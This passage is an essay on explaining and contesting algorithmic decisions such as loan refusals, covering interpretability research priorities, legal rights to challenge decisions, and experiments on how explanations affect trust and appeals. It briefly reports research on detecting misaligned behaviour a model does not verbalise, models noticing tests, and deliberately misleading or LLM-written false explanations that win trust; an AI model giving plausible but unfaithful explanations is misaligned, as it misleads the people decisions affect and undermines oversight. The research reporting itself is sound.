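
### What laboratories want from the research

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", meaning work that directly solves safety problems. The team had already published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) sets out the new approach. In a talk the day after the announcement, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda explained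 the change through case studies, including Anthropic's work on whether Claude recognises when it is being tested.

Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, alongside basic research on how models represent things and generalise. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

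The team is also developing other ways to read a model's internal states. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that lists the concepts a model represents at each layer. The new version identified intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the original, though they present the result as preliminary.

Lindsey also sees a growing need to explain clearly to the public why AI systems have misbehaved. But a model that refuses someone a loan may be working exactly as the lender intended.

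### What a circuit could tell the refused applicant

Many credit scores come from models that these tools were not designed for, such as logistic regressions and large sets of decision trees. Neural networks have no clear advantage on loan data, and decision trees did slightly better than neural networks in Blattner and colleagues' tests. Logistic regressions and decision trees work directly with named factors, so they have no hidden concepts to decode. Each step in a large set of trees has a known meaning, but the set is hard to understand because it has too many steps.

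Suppose the lender in the invented case did use a neural network. Its circuit might include a feature that becomes active only when the credit history is short and card utilisation is high, and that adds 4 points. Finding this feature would reveal the joint effect, which is not visible in the Shapley shares. But the lender could find the same effect with less work by changing those two factors and comparing the scores. The applicant also has no practical reason to care which of the two networks described earlier produced the 4 points, because paying down their cards would have the same effect in both.

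Knowing the circuit would not explain why the lender set the limit at 6. It also could not settle the questions that participants in Schmude and colleagues' study asked about who was responsible for a system and whether it was right to use it.

Looking inside the network is more useful when a language model reads the whole application file, because nobody can list every detail that might influence the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a model's activations could reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer these from context. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify people's native language from essays they had written in English. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essay. Its activations therefore contained information that it could not reliably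 report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, could often identify the native language from the essay alone.

A lender's language model might likewise infer an applicant's native language from a covering letter and never mention it. The description would not show that this affected the decision, but it would give an auditor something to test. The auditor could rewrite a sample of letters in a different style, keep the financial details the same and check whether the decisions changed.

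The applicant would need training to read an attribution graph even if the lender provided one, and a full application file is far longer than the prompts that took researchers hours to analyze. The applicant could understand a conclusion from the auditor such as "the model refused more people whose letters contained certain grammatical errors." But they would have to trust the auditor, because they could not repeat the test.

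## What a person needs in order to contest a decision

A refused applicant who cannot test the lender's model may still be able to challenge the refusal if there is a procedure for it. For example, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City could not end people's welfare payments without first giving them notice of the reasons, a chance to answer them and an impartial official who would explain the result. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people in the US should have a similar right against AI decisions, including those made by private companies. Most US proposals for regulating AI concentrate on whole systems, for example through audits and impact assessments, which can improve a lender's model without reopening anyone's refusal.

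The table divides a challenge into five steps. Explanations supply only some of the information a person needs.

| Step | What the person needs to know | Explanation that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | That an AI system played a part, who is responsible, and how and when to object | A general description, for the system's role only |
| Access to data and reasons | What the decision-maker recorded about them and how it counted | The factors that counted, or a counterfactual, along with a copy of the data |
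| A ground of objection | What the decision-maker should have done | A justification, if it states the rules |
| Review | Who will look again, and what they can change | None |
| A reasoned reply | Why the objection succeeded or failed | A justification that answers the objection |

### From notice to a reasoned reply

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, studied what people want to know once they have been notified. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes short-term. Each read a fictional letter in which their own city accused them of illegal short-term renting, warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object. The letter disclosed that the city used an AI system to detect such cases. Participants then saw a sheet about the system, based on one that Amsterdam had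 designed but not yet used.

The sheet included a feature attribution, in which the street code added 3.87 to the fraud risk, the data on whether the report was anonymous added 2.5 and the floor area added 0.63. All the participants wanted to know why the system had flagged them, but they could not tell from these figures what they had supposedly done wrong. "Don't give me these numbers," one said. Many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision.

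Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the system worked, because they weren't sure how they would use that information in an objection. Those who wanted to question the model's design were mainly people with experience of AI fairness. Nine of the 21 participants had backgrounds in computer science or engineering, so the study probably overstates how much technical detail the public wants.

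People may also understand reasons better if they can discuss them. Schmude (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, summarises a study of 30 people in Vienna who received explanations of the Austrian employment agency's algorithm. Participants welcomed explanations given as a dialogue, while those who received written explanations had trouble remembering and applying them.

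Even someone who understands the reasons for a decision may be unable to check them. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a loan applicant whose lender cites insufficient credit history and too much debt. She can't check whether the lender assessed her data correctly or how it treated similar applicants. Stewart proposes a right to submit altered applications to a system and see whether the result changes, without seeing the system's internal workings.

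With this right, the applicant in the invented case could test all 16 combinations of the four factors and work out the lender's entire decision rule. Many lenders would resist this. For high-risk uses, Stewart suggests that licensed representatives run the tests for the person.

A reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough information to disagree with the system. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) describes the Dutch childcare benefits cases, in which officials relied on opaque risk assessments because they had no further insight into them. A reviewer who sees only the score is likely to repeat it. Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study generally preferred a human reviewer, who could deal with unclear cases. Many also wanted help from an independent third party with legal and technical knowledge.

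A challenge can still fail at the last step. In Stewart's example, a credit bureau acknowledges an error but does not update the record. In a useful reply, the lender would tell the invented applicant which entry it had corrected and give the new score and decision. If it rejected the objection, it would have to explain why, not just resend the original explanation.

### Four grounds of objection

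A prediction is hard to prove wrong. A refused applicant cannot show that they would have repaid a loan they never received, whereas someone accused of renting out a home illegally can produce a licence. The applicant can object only to how the lender reached its prediction or used it. The table gives four grounds for objecting, with details added to the invented case.

| Ground | Example | Would a faithful explanation of the score expose it? | What else the applicant needs |
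|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The credit file shows high card utilisation, but the cards are almost unused | Only if it names utilisation | The recorded figure and proof of the right one |
| A rule wrongly applied | The lender's policy allows existing customers a score of up to 10, but it applied the limit of 6 for new customers | No | The lender's policy |
| An unlawful or unfair rule | The penalty for a short credit history falls mostly on recent immigrants, who repay as reliably as others | It might name credit history, but would not show this effect | Results for many applicants, and a legal standard |
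| Circumstances the system could not see | The applicant missed the payment while in hospital | No | A reviewer who may depart from the score |

In the first case, the applicant would get the loan if the lender corrected the utilisation figure, but a notice listing only the two largest Shapley shares would omit that figure. A copy of the credit file would reveal the error without any explanation. Unlike the file, an explanation can show which errors matter. If the delinquency were the mistake, correcting it alone would not change the refusal.

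Explanations can even mislead an applicant when the lender has misapplied its own rule. Under the policy in the table, an existing customer with a score of 9.5 should have got the loan. If the lender applied the wrong limit, a counterfactual based on that limit would correctly show that lower card utilisation would have led to approval. The applicant might then spend months paying down their cards to get a loan they were already entitled to.

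A faithful explanation can expose an unlawful rule if the law bans a factor outright, as the Consumer Credit Directive does with social media data. A factor that is lawful in itself but has an unfair effect is harder to contest, because the effect appears only when someone compares many people's results.

Stewart describes a case where such a comparison worked. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examined the results of a hiring algorithm used by the tutoring company iTutorGroup and found that it systematically filtered out applicants over 55. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. An honest explanation naming age would also have exposed the problem, but without one, a rejected applicant could not have seen the pattern from their own result.

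Objections about circumstances the system didn't consider depend almost entirely on the reviewer. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), which makes recommendations on US government systems, gives the example of a disability benefit for which the legal standard is "medical necessity". It says the factors an automated system considers should not become the only way to meet that standard, so applicants must be able to put other relevant factors to the reviewer. In the invented case, the applicant accepts the lender's account of how the delinquency counted but wants someone to decide whether a payment missed in hospital should count in the same way.

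### Legal experts' views of four explanations

In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of a refused loan against the GDPR. Nine experts answered a questionnaire as if they were a bank's legal adviser, and the researchers held six follow-up interviews. The bank's model, a large set of decision trees trained on German credit data, was correct about 82% of the time. Each expert saw a general ranking of the factors and two of three explanations specific to the customer. The table summarises their opinions.

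| Explanation | Clear to an average customer? | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of each factor across all customers (global SHAP) | No | No | No |
| Importance of each factor for this customer (local SHAP) | Divided | Divided | No |
| Similar applications that would succeed (DiCE) | Mostly no | Yes, by a small majority | No |
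| Rules that led to refusal or would lead to approval (LORE) | Divided | No or unsure | Divided |

One expert thought with the DiCE counterfactuals "the consumer is empowered to verify that their data are entered correctly". Another found it hard to see how an individual could use any explanation to assess the risk of discrimination, and said this one didn't help. These comments fit the loan example, in which explanations reveal wrong data better than they reveal an unfair rule. In two of the interviews, experts argued strongly for adding a justification.

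Only four experts judged the rules and six judged the counterfactuals, so the differences between methods mean little. The low marks for checking lawfulness are more informative. State and colleagues assumed that the explanations were truthful to the model, so the experts' doubts did not depend on suspecting the bank of manipulating them. Poor presentation may explain some of the criticism, since several experts found the charts confusing and wanted plain text.

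### Justification or technical explanation

Górski concludes that a technical explanation alone does not fulfil the right to an explanation in EU consumer credit law. He calls such explanations a "regulatory fiction", because a lender can formally comply with transparency rules without giving the applicant anything useful. He cites studies, including his own, in which lawyers struggled to understand the output of explanation tools.

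Górski's argument rests on a distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they defend it. We expect judges to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects the two, not to report which neurons fired or what mood they were in while they considered the case. Judges often rely on expert witnesses, but they cannot justify a ruling just by saying that an expert decided it. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet a similar standard. Its justification should set out the facts and the applicable legal and contractual provisions, and explain how they lead to the decision. Both the applicant and the bank's regulators could then examine it.

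This would help people contest a decision on the grounds that explanations of a model don't cover. An applicant who receives the lender's policy can notice that the lender applied the wrong limit or question whether the policy is lawful. But Górski also expects justification to give people knowledge they can act on, and it may not do that. The invented applicant couldn't learn from "We lend only to people with a reliable repayment record" that lower card utilisation would have been enough for approval.

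Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, found support for part of this view among 14 experts in AI regulation and design. The experts discussed an algorithm that France's family benefits agency uses to detect fraud. One pointed out that describing how a system works does not show that a decision is "correct, accurate, and legit".

The objection to relying on justification is that the stated grounds may not be the real ones. The hypothetical lender could write that the applicant had missed a payment and that its policy is to avoid unreliable borrowers. It could send the same letter even if its model had refused the applicant because of their postcode. The applicant might then prove that the missed payment was a bank error, and the lender could still refuse them again.

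A system that influences a decision can go unexamined if the decision also has a separate justification, as in the US case *State v. Loomis* (2016). The defendant objected that he could not verify the risk score the court had considered at his sentencing, because the company that produced it kept its method secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the score to be used. Górski notes that courts accepted this secrecy where a separate rationale for the decision existed. The judge's other reasons may well have been sincere, but the defendant could not find out how much the score had influenced his sentence.

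Górski partly recognises the problem. He describes justification as "persuasive" and thinks a language model could write a "seemingly convincing" one. Because language models can invent facts, he suggests giving them the output of technical explanation tools and adding a layer of logical rules written by experts. This would base the justification on the scoring model, but only as accurately as the tools describe it. An article in Tech Policy Press warns that methods such as Shapley values and LIME may be inaccurate and create misplaced trust, so they are not a reliable basis for overturning a decision.

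An applicant who wants to contest a decision needs a true account of which factors affected it, and then a justification for using those factors. In the EU, a lender already cannot offer only the justification, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

A justification is also easier to challenge if there is a standard to measure it against. Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether the law sets the details in advance or leaves them for later interpretation, and by whether it emphasises procedure or gives people substantive rights. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of the schemes they examine, sets many details in advance. Cardholders have 60 days to dispute a charge, and the card issuer must resolve the dispute within 90 days. Under the GDPR, an organisation has a month to tell the person what it has done about their challenge,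 or three months if the complexity or number of requests makes that necessary. But the GDPR doesn't specify what would make a challenge succeed, so a refused applicant might get a hearing without knowing what they have to prove.

### Challenging the system as a whole

Someone who successfully disputes their own refusal may leave the rule in place for everyone else. The experts in Schmude and colleagues' study thought people could challenge a pattern of decisions more effectively together, for example through a class action, although they considered this route underdeveloped in the EU. Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' interviews generally wanted to resolve their own cases individually, but they also thought a group would have a better chance of discrediting the system. Members of a group could also compare letters and notice repeated errors that no individual explanation would reveal.

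Organisations may worry about how many people will contest decisions. One of the regulation experts predicted that institutions with a proper procedure would be "submerged by requests and contestation". Another thought that people should be able to judge whether a decision is acceptable, so that they don't object only to cause delay. Clear reasons could help people make that judgement, but might also alert them to errors they would otherwise have missed.

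### How often challenges succeed

Stewart examined 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including jobs, credit, housing and benefits. Of these, 120 had ended. People who obtained at least some evidence about the system won or settled 101 of 109 cases, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart classified a lack of evidence as the main obstacle in about three-quarters of all 168 cases, and a lack of reasons as the main obstacle in 7%.

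These figures do not show that access to evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. People with strong cases are more likely to sue and to obtain evidence, and people who receive no reasons may never sue. The method also biases the figures towards this result. Stewart drew the regulatory cases from settlements above $50,000, consent decrees and formal findings, most of which count as successes by definition. One person classified all the cases. That person counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which people with strong cases are more likely to do.

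Evidence was also not enough when the law gave people no claim. In all six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full access to evidence about the algorithm, but the cases failed because a US law, Section 230, protected the platforms from liability.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. In February 2026, the European Commission reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users had appealed internally since the law took effect. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, using the largest platforms' own reports, that these platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they resolved in the second half of 2025.

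Few users take a dispute further. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears these cases, received just over 24,000 complaints in the year to March 2026, according to Courthouse News. Jahangir reports in Tech Policy Press that the centre overturned more than three-quarters of the platform decisions in 1,500 disputes, though not always because the platform had been wrong.

These rates cover both human and automated decisions, and only those that users appealed, so they don't show how often automated systems make mistakes. They are also a poor guide to what would happen if more people challenged loan refusals. The user and the reviewer can both compare a deleted post with the platform's published rules, and restoring it usually costs the platform little. But a refused loan applicant may not have seen the credit file or the lender's policy, and a lender that reverses its decision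 risks losing the money it lends.

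## How people respond to the explanations they receive

A review procedure helps only people who use it, and the explanation they receive may affect whether they do. An applicant who finds a bad explanation convincing may decide against a challenge that would have succeeded. Researchers have tested how explanations affect trust, the ability to notice errors and the intention to appeal, mostly by asking people to imagine a decision.

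### An imagined court ruling

University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin announced a study on 10 November 2026 in a ResponseSource press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read how the AI worked, a second read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

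Participants answered on seven-point scales. Their confidence that the process was reliable averaged 2.82 without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation. Both averages are above the scale's midpoint of 4, so people who received an explanation still leaned towards appealing.

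Explaining how an AI system works in general reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as explaining its recommendation, even though the general explanation gave them little information about whether the court had decided their own case correctly. Much of the effect may therefore not depend on people learning anything that would help them judge their chances on appeal.

The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust. Such percentages usually come from statistical analysis of participants' own ratings. The researchers assigned the explanations at random but could not do the same with the feeling of respect, and someone who trusts a court for another reason may also report feeling more respected by it.

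A useful explanation would discourage appeals when the ruling is right and encourage them when it is wrong, so fewer appeals are a good result only if the ruling was right. The announcement doesn't mention a comparison between right and wrong rulings or a condition with a false explanation, so the results don't show whether participants would have noticed if the ruling or the explanation was wrong.

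### Wrong refusals of a credit card

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the UK, published an experiment that did include wrong decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they had applied for a credit card. Each participant saw five applicant profiles with the lender's decisions, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for every correct answer.

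One approval and one refusal were correct. The other three refusals were wrong. In the first, the algorithm used a debt collection record that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In the second, it used only debt collections and ignored an income of £180,000. In the third, it used several factors but ignored an income of £280,000.

Each participant randomly received one of four types of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm beside the averages for past applicants, without showing which items affected the decision. The second listed only the factors the algorithm had used, with their importance and whether they helped or harmed the application. The third combined the information in the first two, but only for the factors used, and the fourth added the exact decision rule to the third. None of the explanations was deliberately false, so the experiment tested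 how well people use broadly faithful explanations.

| Outcome | All data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct approval | 96% | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Accepted the correct refusal | 94% | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Challenged the refusal based on one factor | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Challenged the refusal that ignored relevant factors | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
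| Knew which factor mattered most | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
| Felt they had enough information | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about disagreeing with a wrong decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The last three columns give the difference from the first explanation in percentage points. People who saw the factors learned more about what the algorithm used and were more satisfied with the information. They were slightly better at noticing wrong data, but much less likely to object to a poor rule. Only 31% of those who saw the exact rule challenged the decision to refuse the applicant who earned £280,000.

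Belton and colleagues suggest that people who can see a rule check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule is good. The applicant in the invented loan case could make the same mistake. Given the points table, they could confirm that their score of 9.5 is above the limit of 6 and conclude that the refusal was right, without asking why a short credit history should add 4 points.

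The layout may also have contributed. The first explanation put the applicant's income next to the average for past applicants, about £43,000, so an income of £280,000 would have stood out. The other explanations left income out because the algorithm had not used it. Participants in every group saw the income in the applicant's profile, but the profile did not show the average. The layout can't explain the effect of the rule, though, because the last two explanations differed only in whether they included it. Adding the rule reduced challenges to the three wrong refusals by 2, 12 and 5 percentage points.

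The people who accepted these refusals may also not have been mistaken. The researchers classified a decision as wrong if it did not match their own predictions of who would miss a payment. Participants could check the data error directly, but in the other two cases they had to judge the applicant. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the applicant who earned £280,000 had also made a late payment and was using 80% of their credit limit, so someone could reasonably think a lender should refuse them. The experiment clearly shows that fuller explanations reduced objections, but the conclusion that they worsened people's judgement depends on the researchers' classification.

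On average, people who saw all the data challenged 73% of the wrong refusals, and people who saw the rule challenged 61%. In both groups, no more than about 7% challenged the correct refusal. The rule therefore narrowed the gap between how people treated wrong and correct decisions, rather than just making them more willing to accept refusals of every kind. An explanation should widen that gap. But the correct refusal was an easy case. The applicant had four recent debt collections, a low income and almost no credit left, so people might have accepted it with hardly any explanation.

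Belton and colleagues contrast participants' greater confidence with their worse performance, but the annex shows that participants were asked how confident they would feel about disagreeing "if you thought it was wrong". A person can be confident about objecting to an error and still fail to notice one. The results on whether people felt they had enough information are easier to interpret, because those who felt best informed were also the least likely to challenge the two refusals based on poor rules.

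One of the comprehension questions had a similar problem. The correct answer was that the algorithm compares applicants with similar people and flags risky ones for manual review. Another option said that it looks at the applicant's profile before flagging risky ones, which fits the printed rule fairly well. Only 46% of people who saw all the data chose the correct answer, and the share was 12 points lower among those who saw the rule.

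Every participant received some explanation, because the researchers thought people could not usefully judge a decision they knew nothing about. The experiment therefore compares explanations with each other and doesn't show whether any is better than none.

### Empty and false reasons

A 1978 experiment suggests that a reason can persuade people even if it contains no information. Ellen Langer and her co-authors had people ask to go ahead of others at a university photocopier. When the request was to copy five pages, 60% of those asked agreed if they heard no reason, and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. When the reason was that the person had to make copies, which is true of anyone at a photocopier, 93% agreed. For 20 pages, 24% agreed with or without this empty reason, and 42% agreed if the person was in a rush. People seem to look at a reason more closely when accepting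 it would inconvenience them, and a refused loan matters much more than a wait at a photocopier.

Eiband and colleagues tested the idea again in 2019 with an AI system that recommended food. Participants who received empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who received real ones. The study had only 30 participants in three groups, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

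False explanations can do more harm than empty ones, because they can hide what a person would object to. In 2020 Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model for bail decisions that explicitly used race and gender. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's outputs but mentioned other, related factors. People with legal training were far more willing to trust the model when the explanation concealed its use of race and gender. They had no way to detect the concealment from the explanation, since it predicted the model's decisions well. The study is close to a direct test of whether readers can tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one.

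Language models make such explanations easy to write. In 2025, Danry and colleagues tested how false explanations written by a language model affected people's beliefs about whether news headlines were true. The false explanations changed beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than false labels with no explanation. They were less persuasive when their arguments were logically invalid. However, readers can sometimes check claims about the world, unlike claims about what happened inside a lender's model.

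People don't always fall for false explanations. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to decide whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with advice from an AI. Some participants received "bogus explanations", which the researchers define as plausible but not very faithful. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation, and people generally tended towards their own intuition. The explanations may have given them something specific to disagree with. This result may not apply to decisions such as lending, because most people have opinions about pop songs but few know how a lender should weigh a credit inquiry. The study also compared bogus explanations only with no explanation, so it doesn't show whether people would have responded differently to faithful ones.

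### When the AI is wrong

Other experiments vary whether the AI's answer is right, rather than whether its explanation is true. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated the suitability of six job applicants. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also received explanations of the scores.

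The researchers expected explanations to help people notice when a score didn't fit the CV. Participants moved further from the inaccurate scores than from the accurate ones, which shows that they could often see something was wrong. But those who had explanations moved less far from the inaccurate scores than those who didn't. When the scores were accurate, the explanations made little difference. Since all the inaccurate scores were too low, this extra trust would harm suitable applicants, who would never see the explanation that helped persuade the recruiter.

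*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports how often people gave up their own answer for the AI's. Among people with no previous experience of AI who read text explanations, 76.7% switched when the AI was right and 73.3% switched when it was wrong. The explanations persuaded these people but barely helped them tell good advice from bad. Across all types of explanation, people with experience of AI followed it into an error 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for people without. But text explanations also persuaded experienced people less often when the AI was right.

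*Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports two studies of predictive policing in which no type of explanation improved appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches how well a system performs. Participants in the first study still reported the most trust when they received a hybrid explanation, so that explanation would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only reported trust.

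By contrast, in *It seems smart but it acts stupid*, people estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI, and explanations in a human-like style increased trust only when the AI was highly accurate, which is what a good explanation should do. Seeing the AI's advice 20 times may have helped people form their own view of its quality, whereas a refused applicant normally sees only one decision.

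Hunsicker and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which explanations helped people detect errors. In one, from 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed students a model that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow in the background. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the model. After seeing that the explanations highlighted the snow, only 3 did. Cau and Spano's participants, described earlier, also made more accurate loan decisions with counterfactuals.

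The snow experiment and the FCA's results are compatible. When an explanation points to snow, people can see without any expertise that it should not count. In the FCA's hardest case, the algorithm wrongly ignored income, and an explanation that lists only the factors used does not mention any that are missing. An applicant is therefore more likely to notice that a lender used their postcode than that it overlooked their savings.

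### The feeling of understanding

People often believe they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002, after finding that people rated their understanding of everyday devices lower once they had tried to explain how the devices worked. In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for the same effect in explainable AI, in two studies with 40 and 107 people who had no technical background. Participants used feature attributions for individual decisions to form an idea of how a model behaved overall, and became less confident in their understanding when the researchers tested it.

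A refused applicant will probably never take such a test, so nothing would correct the illusion. The policing study suggests that its participants may also have believed they understood the system better than they did.

Studies that measure understanding by asking people whether they understand are difficult to interpret. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote explanations of the charts that explainable AI tools produce. With these written explanations, ordinary users felt they understood the AI's decisions better and trusted the AI more, and the rise in perceived understanding partly accounted for the rise in trust. If feeling that they understand is enough to make people trust an AI, a fluent but mistaken explanation could also win their trust.

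In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) fit explanations to how people already think. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. Interviewees mentioned cues such as a lack of detail about using the product and an incoherent story. The researchers then instructed a language model to refer to such cues when explaining why a system had classified a review as fake. In a test with 166 people, participants rated these explanations as more understandable, satisfying, trustworthy and persuasive than highlighted words.

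Highlighted words are a weak baseline, since fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. Naveed and colleagues also warn that free-form text can "over-persuade users" without helping them understand. The greater risk is that an explanation built from people's own ideas about fake reviews will sound right to them even if the system relied on something else. Ratings of understandability and trust can't show whether the system actually used the cues the explanation cites.

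### Respect as a reason to explain

Some people think an explanation is worth having even if it never helps correct an error. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* examines why it matters that people can contest a court's decision. On a utilitarian theory, it matters because it corrects mistakes. On rights-based theories, it also respects people as rational agents who can govern their own lives, and on relational theories, as members of a society too. On the last two views, a court owes reasons even to someone who is certain to lose the appeal. The feeling of respect in the Dublin study would then matter in itself, and not only because it makes people easier to satisfy.

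But this argument gives little support to explanations that are only plausible. Giving someone false reasons is a way of managing their reaction, and hardly treats them as a rational agent. The recipient might feel respected and report high trust in a survey, but would probably feel insulted on learning the truth. An explanation can be short or general and still show respect, as long as it is true.

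Explanations are only one way to show respect. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found in two experiments that ordinary people consider proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. Making the AI's decisions easier to interpret narrowed the gap, and so did giving people a hearing. A hearing also lets people raise circumstances the system had no data on, such as the hospital stay in the invented case.

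### Imagined decisions and real ones

Most of these experiments used vignettes, which are short descriptions of an imagined situation. Researchers can give everyone the same case and change only the explanation, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the explanation caused it. They can also choose in advance which decisions are wrong, which is rarely possible with real loan refusals.

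Vignettes are much less reliable for predicting what people will do. Choosing a high number on an appeal scale takes a moment, whereas a real appeal may require documents, money and weeks of waiting. Participants' motives also differ from those of real applicants. The FCA paid participants for correct answers, so they gained nothing by challenging a refusal they thought was right. A real applicant wants the loan and might challenge the refusal anyway.

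Vignettes can also make errors easier to find than they would be in a real application. The FCA's participants saw the applicant's true details just before the lender's message and knew that the algorithm could make mistakes. More than nine in ten noticed the false debt collection record. Real applicants must rely on memory or request their credit file, and many may not know what their card utilisation was on the day they applied. But they know far more about their own lives than a participant learns from a short profile, and might recognise at once that a debt was never theirs.

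Research on people who have been through a real AI-assisted decision is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the justice system, found no study of how AI had affected people in the UK whose cases it had helped triage, advise on or decide. The evaluations had mostly measured efficiency and how well the systems performed their tasks.

Lenders could run more realistic tests without deceiving anyone. A lender could randomly send refused applicants one of several truthful explanations, then record how many challenged the refusal and how many succeeded. It would also have to check a sample of unchallenged refusals for errors. Otherwise, it couldn't distinguish an explanation that led people to accept mistaken refusals from one that prevented needless complaints.

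## What an explanation mandate would reward

Under nearly every duty to explain, the decision-maker writes the explanation. A lender writing to an applicant, for example, chooses the explanation method, the wording and often the number of reasons. The applicant can judge whether the letter sounds right but, without access to the model, usually can't tell whether it describes how the model reached its decision. A lender that wants fewer complaints therefore benefits from a convincing letter, whether or not it is accurate.

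### What a soothing letter is worth

As an invented example, suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year and can send either of two explanation letters. Of the refused applicants, 6% appeal after a faithful explanation and 4% after a soothing one that sounds reasonable but misdescribes the decision. Each appeal costs the lender €50 in staff time. The Dublin study of court rulings suggests that explanations can make people less inclined to appeal, but it did not compare faithful explanations with soothing ones.

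saving = refusals × difference in appeal rates × cost per appeal = 100,000 × 0.02 × €50 = €100,000

If a regulator discovers the soothing letters, it fines the lender €1 million. The expected cost of the fine is its size multiplied by the chance of discovery, so the fine deters a lender that cares only about money if

chance of discovery > saving ÷ fine = €100,000 ÷ €1,000,000 = 10%

The result is sensitive to the assumptions.

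| Change to the example | Saving | Fine | Chance of discovery needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €100,000 | €1 million | 10% |
| Each appeal costs €200 | €400,000 | €1 million | 40% |
| The lender uses the letters for five years before any fine | €500,000 | €1 million | 50% over the five years |
| Appeals fall only to 5.5% | €25,000 | €1 million | 2.5% |
| The fine is ten times larger | €100,000 | €10 million | 1% |

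The calculation leaves out several reasons for a lender to be honest. Bad publicity could cost it far more than €100,000, and a false reason could become evidence in a lawsuit. Many employees would refuse to write misleading letters, and some would report a manager who asked them to. Appeals can also make the lender money by correcting mistakes. If one in ten of the 2,000 missing appeals would have led to a reliable borrower worth €500 in profit, the soothing letter would cost the lender €100,000, as much as it saved.

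But reputation may be a weak safeguard. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) points out that people who expect to keep dealing with each other have a reason to explain themselves truthfully, because a lie would make others trust them less later. A refused applicant may never deal with the lender again, and a false explanation could damage the lender's reputation only if the applicant discovered the lie.

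A lender could also end up with the soothing letter without anyone intending to mislead, if it tests several versions and keeps the one that produces the fewest complaints. Sometimes that will be the faithful letter. In the FCA's credit card experiment, people who saw the exact decision rule challenged fewer wrong refusals than people who saw only the data. A lender with similar results would have a financial reason to publish its rule, but part of the saving would come from people challenging fewer of its mistakes.

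### Choosing among defensible explanations

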